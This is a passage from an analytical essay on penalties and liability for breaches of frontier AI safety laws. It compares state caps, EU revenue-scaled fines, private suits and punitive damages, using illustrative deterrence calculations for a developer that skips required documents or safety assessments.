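
Under the US Constitution, a plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, but had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 recover damages and rejected the claims of the other 6,332, because an error that no outsider sees does no concrete harm. If an AI firm skipped a safety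 test and exposed people to a small risk, those people would be in much the same position as the 6,332.

Facebook's users faced an easier standard before *TransUnion*. Locke Lord (2020) report that a federal appeals court did not require them to show any injury beyond the violation of the Illinois biometric act. State courts can set their own rules, and the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that a violation of the act is enough to sue. A state that wanted private suits over safety violations could therefore allow them in its own courts.

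Arbitration clauses, which are common in terms of service, can keep a case out of court even when someone has suffered a loss. They send disputes to a private arbitrator and usually rule out class actions. After settling a suit over Tag Suggestions, Facebook tried to move a similar one about Instagram to arbitration, according to Biometric Update's *After final approval in $650M biometric data privacy suit, Facebook seeks arbitration*. But a clause binds only people who agreed to it, and bystanders and attorneys general usually haven't. It would therefore block few claims from the victims of a catastrophe, but many from the paying customers who are best placed to notice a smaller violation.

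Causation becomes harder to prove as more people and tools contribute to the harm. If an attacker builds a weapon with help from two AI models and a textbook, the victims must identify the models and show that the attacker would have failed without one of them. If they have a 40 percent chance of identifying the models and a 30 percent chance of proving that one was necessary, only about one case in eight succeeds.

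### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Even a fully successful lawsuit can deter too little if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can lose no more than its assets, so it treats any larger accident as if it cost only that much. As a result, it takes too little care and has less reason to buy insurance.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of harm and the developer could pay at most $300 billion. A safety test would reduce the chance of the catastrophe from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, but would cost the developer $40 million by delaying a release. The test is worthwhile for society because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. But if the developer is liable for any catastrophe its model causes, the test reduces its expected payment by only $30 million, so the developer skips the test.

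Shavell found that liability for negligence can work better in this situation, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if an accident happens. In the example, running the test would remove the developer's whole expected liability of $60 million, so the developer would pay for the delay. But this works only if a court would later discover that the developer had skipped the test and consider that negligent. If the developer could pay only $150 billion, its expected liability would be $30 million and it would skip the test under either rule.

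### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way to make companies pay for such risks in advance in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make developers liable for harm from dangerous AI activities without proof of negligence, and require them to carry insurance. Courts normally reserve punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation, for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's most unusual idea is to award them also when a smaller accident reveals that a company had taken an uninsurable risk, meaning a risk of harm so large that neither the company nor its insurers could pay for it.

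In the example above, the company can pay $300 billion of the $1 trillion, so $700 billion of harm is uninsurable. Skipping the test adds a one in 10,000 chance of that harm, or $70 million in expectation. Suppose the same weakness has a 2 percent chance of causing a minor accident that leads to a successful suit. The punitive damages in that suit should be

$70 million ÷ 0.02 = $3.5 billion

This applies the familiar rule of harm divided by probability to a harm that has not happened. The company's expected punitive damages are then $70 million. Adding the $30 million in expected liability for the catastrophe itself gives the full expected harm of skipping the test, so the company runs the test.

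The size of the award depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The award is $35 billion if the jury thinks skipping the test adds a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, but $350 million if it thinks the chance is one in 100,000. Weil's supporters can answer that a rough estimate is better than treating the risk as zero, as courts do now. But a company would find it very hard to plan for a liability that can vary a hundredfold depending on the choice of expert witness.

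The Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages, holding in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the victim of the minor accident lost $5 million, an award of $3.5 billion would be 700 times that. The Court later ruled that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. But in 1993 it had upheld an award of more than 500 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater losses. A statute that authorised Weil's damages would give companies fair warning, but courts might still reject a multiple of 700.

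Weil's approach also requires small accidents that come from the same weakness as the large ones. A model that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe would give no earlier case to bring to court. When small accidents do occur, a company facing $3.5 billion in damages has a much stronger reason to hide them or settle quietly. The proposal would therefore work best alongside a duty to report incidents, with a penalty for failing to report well above $1 million.

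### The industry's case against private suits

Business groups argue that private suits enrich lawyers and bear little relation to harm. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), which campaigns for free enterprise, calls the Illinois biometric act a windfall for class actions. The Facebook settlement gives this criticism some support. Claimants received at least $345 each without showing any loss, while their lawyers shared $97.5 million. Nearly four in five eligible users never filed a claim, which suggests that many did not feel seriously wronged, although some may not have seen the notice.

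Defenders of the act reply that it is meant to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. Biometric Update quotes the Illinois Supreme Court's view that substantial liability was one of the main ways the legislature meant to protect people's data. People can't replace their face as they can a stolen password, and the loss has no market price. On this view, $345 per claimant is no more arbitrary than a speeding fine. This is a strong argument about deterrence, but it does not explain why the total should depend on how many times a worker scanned a finger.

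White Castle warned of "annihilative liability" that could bankrupt companies of any size, according to the law firm Horwood Marcus & Berk. The National Association of Manufacturers' brief in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), filed with other trade associations whose members employ more than 2.9 million people, asked the court to reconsider. A company that faces even a small chance of ruin may settle a weak case. Paying $100 million to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $17 billion would be reasonable. This is the industry's best argument, but it is an argument against uncapped totals and badly defined violations. Illinois fixed much of the problem by amending the act while keeping the right to sue.

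Fear of lawsuits can also make companies too cautious. For example, Google's selfie feature would probably not have harmed most of the people who could not use it. Any penalty gives AI developers some reason to test less and publish vaguer frameworks, but that reason would probably be stronger with many plaintiffs than with one attorney general, who can be lenient with a candid company.

### Designs that combine public and private enforcement

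Several American laws let private people sue only after the government has had a chance to act. Under the Clean Water Act, anyone affected by pollution can sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. Any civil penalty goes to the US Treasury, but the plaintiff can recover legal costs. Environmental groups can therefore afford to sue but do not earn more from a higher penalty, which weakens the incentive that leads to too much enforcement in Landes and Posner's model.

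California uses a bounty for labour violations. Employees must first notify the state, which can take over the case. If it declines, they can sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf, and since 2024 they and their colleagues have kept 35 percent. SB 53 already protects insiders against retaliation, and a similar clause would also give them a financial reason to disclose hidden incidents. In the invented estimates, raising the chance that someone notices an unreported incident from 20 to 50 percent would raise the chance of a penalty from 6 to 15 percent. But 35 percent of the $1 million cap is only $350,000, which is less than a year's pay for the engineer in the earlier example and much less than the cost of a difficult case, so the bounty would need a higher cap to work.

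Legislators could also let affected individuals, as well as the attorney general, sue for the existing penalty. A 2023 bill in the Texas Legislature would have done this for the state's $25,000 biometric penalty, but the attorney general still has exclusive authority to enforce it. For a company with millions of users, this could recreate the White Castle problem on a larger scale. A safer version would set one total penalty for each violation, credit any amount the company has already paid, and let only the first successful plaintiff collect.

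A state that mainly wants compliance could limit private plaintiffs to injunctions and legal fees. A watchdog could then ask a court to order a developer to publish a missing risk summary. If the developer published promptly, it would owe only the costs of the case. For a visible violation, this may achieve more than a $1 million penalty that the attorney general never seeks. It would do little about an early release, because the model would be on sale long before a judge could rule.

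## Comparing the regimes on two worked cases

Two invented cases with illustrative numbers show how the same regime can deter a cheap violation but not an expensive one. The developer has yearly revenue of $50 billion, between the current yearly rates of OpenAI (about $40 billion) and Anthropic (about $68 billion). The probability of a penalty starts at 25 percent.

In case A, the developer skips a required document that would cost $200,000 to produce. In case B, it skips a safety assessment it had promised in its frontier AI framework, because the assessment would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. The deterrence condition requires a penalty of more than $800,000 in case A and more than $200 million in case B.

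### The two cases under each regime

Under a $1 million cap, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $250,000. That exceeds the gain in case A by only $50,000, which is enough to deter the developer. In case B, it is half a percent of the gain. The higher caps that legislators gave up would not have helped much in case B. New York's original limits of $10 million and $30 million give expected penalties of $2.5 million and $7.5 million. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, the caps in California's SB 1047 give $25 million for a first violation and $75 million for a later one, so they could have deterred the developer in case B only if it had already committed a violation.

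A cap of 3 percent of revenue allows a fine of up to $1.5 billion. If the regulator imposes 5 percent of that maximum, the fine is $75 million and the expected penalty is $18.75 million, which is still too small to deter the violation in case B. The fine would have to exceed about 13 percent of the maximum to deter it.

Suppose a million people can each bring a private suit for $1,000 in statutory damages, and there is a 10 percent chance that they discover the violation and win. The expected cost is $100 million, which is enough to deter both violations.

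| Regime | Assumption | Expected cost to the developer | Deters A? | Deters B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI law, first violation | $1 million | $250,000 | Yes | No |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $750,000 | Yes | No |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, if it passes and covers the conduct | $1 million a day for 100 days | $25 million | Yes | No |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 for each of 100,000 misled customers | $62.5 million | Yes | Yes |
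| California's Unfair Competition Law | One violation and no misled customers | $625 | No | No |
| 3% revenue-scaled fine | 5% of the maximum | $18.75 million | Yes | No |
| 3% revenue-scaled fine | 15% of the maximum | $56.25 million | Yes | Yes |
| Private suits | A million claimants | $100 million | Yes | Yes |
| Private suits | No identifiable injured person | $0 | No | No |

The last row is more realistic for private suits, because neither violation injures anyone by itself. If the early release has a 1 percent chance of leading to a million valid claims, the expected cost falls from $100 million to $1 million. It exceeds the $50 million gain only if that chance is above 50 percent, and few developers would release a model they thought so likely to hurt a million people.

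### What happens when the inputs change

The result in case A is fragile. It fails if the penalty probability falls below 20 percent or if the court imposes less than $800,000. A penalty below $800,000 is quite likely, because the state laws tie the amount to severity and a judge may not consider one missing document severe. This risk is smaller when the violation is visible, because at the 36 percent probability estimated earlier for a missing public document, a penalty of about $560,000 is enough.

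In case B, the gain is 50 times the $1 million penalty under the American cap, so a single penalty cannot deter the violation even if detection is certain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same condition to India's data protection law and gets the opposite result. Its illustrative company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying, but risks a penalty of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Compliance is cheaper if the probability of incurring these losses, which depends partly on whether a data breach happens, is above 2.9 percent. The book concludes that detection matters more than the size of the penalty. That is correct in its example, where the penalty is 25 times the gain, but not in case B.

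The probability of detection matters again once the maximum fine is high. A fine of the full $1.5 billion would deter the violation in case B if the probability of a penalty were just over 3 percent. We estimated earlier that this probability was 11 percent if outsiders could see from the model report that the developer had skipped the assessment, and 4 percent if the developer hid the omission behind a false risk assessment. To deter the violation, the fine would have to reach about 30 percent of the maximum in the first situation and 83 percent in the second.

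Counting more violations can also make up for a low cap. California would need to prove more than 200 violations at $1 million each. New York or Illinois would need 68 if every violation after the first carries $3 million. If all three states counted and penalised the same violations, 30 would be enough. Even 30 would be hard to find in one skipped assessment unless a court counts each day as a separate violation.

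The share of the maximum that regulators impose is the most uncertain input for revenue-scaled fines. The largest European privacy fines range from 3 to 27 percent of the maximum, a range that includes the 13 percent required in case B. Competition law offers a larger sample. EU law caps a cartel fine at 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the European Commission's *Cartel Statistics* (2021) groups 361 fines imposed up to the end of 2019 by percentage of turnover. Of these, 199 (55 percent) were less than 1 percent of turnover, or less than a tenth of the maximum. But 120 were at least a fifth of the maximum, and 25 were at least nine-tenths of it.

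A typical cartel fine would therefore be too small to deter the developer in case B, but the average fine would be large enough. Even if every company paid the lowest amount in its group, the average fine would be 19 percent of the maximum. That share of $1.5 billion is about $286 million, which makes the expected penalty about $71 million. A risk-neutral developer that expected to be treated like a cartel member would comply because of the small chance of a very large fine. This comparison is optimistic because cartels are secret and deliberate, and because the Commission bases their fines on sales of the affected product, so companies that sell little else tend to come closest to the maximum. A developer that also owns a large advertising business would probably pay a smaller share.

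Reputational loss can also change the result. Armour, Mayer and Polo could measure it unusually cleanly because British regulators announced each case only once, after setting the penalty. They found an average reputational loss of nearly nine times the fine. If the same multiple applied to a $1 million penalty, the total loss would be $10 million and the expected loss $2.5 million, far too little to deter the firm in case B. With a $75 million fine, the expected loss would be $187.5 million, more than enough. However, a company's reputation suffers because of what it did, so the loss would not necessarily grow with the fine. The loss may also be close to zero here, because a safety assessment mostly protects outsiders.

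The next table lists the changes that reverse a result and one that does not. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Case and regime | Starting result | Change | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, $1 million cap | Deters | Penalty probability below 20% | Fails |
| A, $1 million cap | Deters | Court imposes less than $800,000 | Fails |
| B, $1 million cap | Fails | Penalty probability of 100% | Still fails |
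| B, $1 million cap | Fails | More than 200 violations | Deters |
| B, $1 million cap | Fails | Reputational loss above $199 million | Deters |
| B, fine at 5% of the maximum | Fails | Penalty probability above 67% | Deters |
| B, fine at 5% of the maximum | Fails | Fine above 13.3% of the maximum | Deters |
| B, fine at 5% of the maximum | Fails | Reputational loss above $125 million | Deters |
| B, fine at 5% of the maximum | Fails | Gain below $18.75 million | Deters |
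| B, $2,500 per misled customer | Deters | Fewer than 80,000 customers | Fails |
| B, private suits | Deters | Chance of success below 5% | Fails |
| B, private suits | Deters | Fewer than 500,000 claimants | Fails |

Whether a penalty deters also depends on what the firm gains by avoiding a delay, and estimates of that gain could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the delay in case B would really cost $5 million, a European fine at 5 percent of the maximum is more than enough to deter, but a penalty capped at $1 million is still too small. The conclusion that one capped penalty cannot deter an early release is therefore much more robust than any conclusion about European fines.

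### Combining regimes

A developer that sells its models worldwide can face several regimes at once. California's act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds its duties to those in other laws and leaves existing remedies intact. A company that pays the state penalty can therefore still owe money under consumer-protection law or EU law.

Even combined, one state penalty and a European fine at 5 percent of the maximum would not deter the early release in case B, because their expected cost is $19 million and the developer gains $50 million. Private suits would fill the $31 million gap only if the release had at least a 31 percent chance of leading to the million valid claims. If a court also made a caught developer give up its gain, the fine would have to exceed $150 million (10 percent of the maximum) rather than $200 million to deter the release.

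Combining a measure that raises the probability of a penalty with one that raises the fine works better than using either alone, because the expected penalty is the probability times the fine. Suppose better detection doubles the probability to 50 percent. With the fine still at 5 percent of the maximum, the expected penalty is $37.5 million. If the regulator instead raises the fine to 7 percent and the probability stays at 25 percent, the expected penalty is $26.25 million. Neither change is enough for case B, but together they raise the expected penalty to $52.5 million.

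Illinois has gone furthest in improving detection. The Illinois General Assembly's text forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general. This makes violations found by an auditor less likely to stay hidden from the state, though the developer chooses what to redact. Better detection would deter far more in case B if the state could then seek a penalty of $200 million.

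Combined regimes can also punish case A too harshly. The document costs $200,000, and a developer that left it out by mistake could face a state penalty, a European fine and a class action. A court order to publish the document is often enough for this violation, because the developer then has to spend the $200,000 anyway.

In case B the model is already on sale, so a court or regulator would have to suspend it. If a week of suspension costs as much as a week of delay, and the state catches one violator in four, suspension deters the developer only if it lasts more than four times as long as the delay the developer avoided.

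### Seven choices, in order

A legislator drafting a penalty, or an analyst assessing one, has to make the choices below in order. For example, a sensible maximum depends on estimates of the gain from a violation and the chance of detection.

1. The drafter first has to decide what the developer must do. If the developer in case B had never promised the assessment, it might have broken no rule in California by skipping it. California's law also excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable, which is easier to argue when the promise is vague. A duty is badly drafted if a serious event occurs and the law turns out not to cover it, as state officials concluded about OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

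2. Next comes the gain from breaking the duty. A single penalty for missing documents and skipped assessments will usually be too high for one or too low for the other. If a developer pays promptly, changes nothing and commits the same violation with its next model, the legislature has probably underestimated the gain.

3. Someone has to be able to notice the violation. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident to both its emergency agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, whereas California normally allows 15 days and sends the report only to its emergency office. California also lets developers redact published documents, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator who acts in time can check it. It is a bad sign when victims keep discovering incidents before the developer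 does, as Hugging Face did in July.

4. The drafter should then define the unit of violation, which the three state laws leave open. The EU avoids much of this problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the penalty clause of the AI Act, the Commission considers how long a violation lasted when it sets a fine, instead of multiplying a fixed sum by the number of days. If lawyers' estimates of the largest penalty for the same failure differ a hundredfold, the unit is too vague.

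5. The maximum should be well above the gain divided by the penalty probability, and the drafter should assume that regulators will impose only part of it. For case B, a maximum of $200 million would work only if courts always imposed all of it. If they usually imposed a fifth, the maximum would have to be $1 billion. A maximum is too low if the worst violators keep reaching it, as General Motors did in 2014. If even deliberate violations attract only a few percent of the maximum, the problem is how regulators use it, and raising it further will achieve little.

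6. The right to sue comes after the maximum because it affects how much a case is worth. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their acts. Wilson Sonsini note that California reserves the civil penalty for its attorney general but has no comparable ban. A customer there might therefore try to base an unfair-competition claim on a breach of SB 53, but would have to show a loss of money or property. Illinois pays the penalties it collects into one of the attorney general's own funds, which gives the office a financial reason to bring cases. With agency-only enforcement, the warning sign is a growing pile of credible complaints without a decision. With private suits, it is a large number of cases about late or incomplete documents and none about skipped assessments.

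7. Finally, the drafter has to decide which orders a court or regulator can make. New York's original clause, in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), allowed declaratory relief as well as injunctions. A declaration is a ruling on what the law requires, and it would suit a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous. A judge could settle the meaning before the next release without first having to penalise anyone. In the EU, a provider that refuses to carry out a safety measure the Commission has requested faces the same 3 percent maximum as for the original violation. If the company pays its penalty while the dangerous practice continues, or if the attorney general has to use a different law to stop it, the statute provides too few orders.
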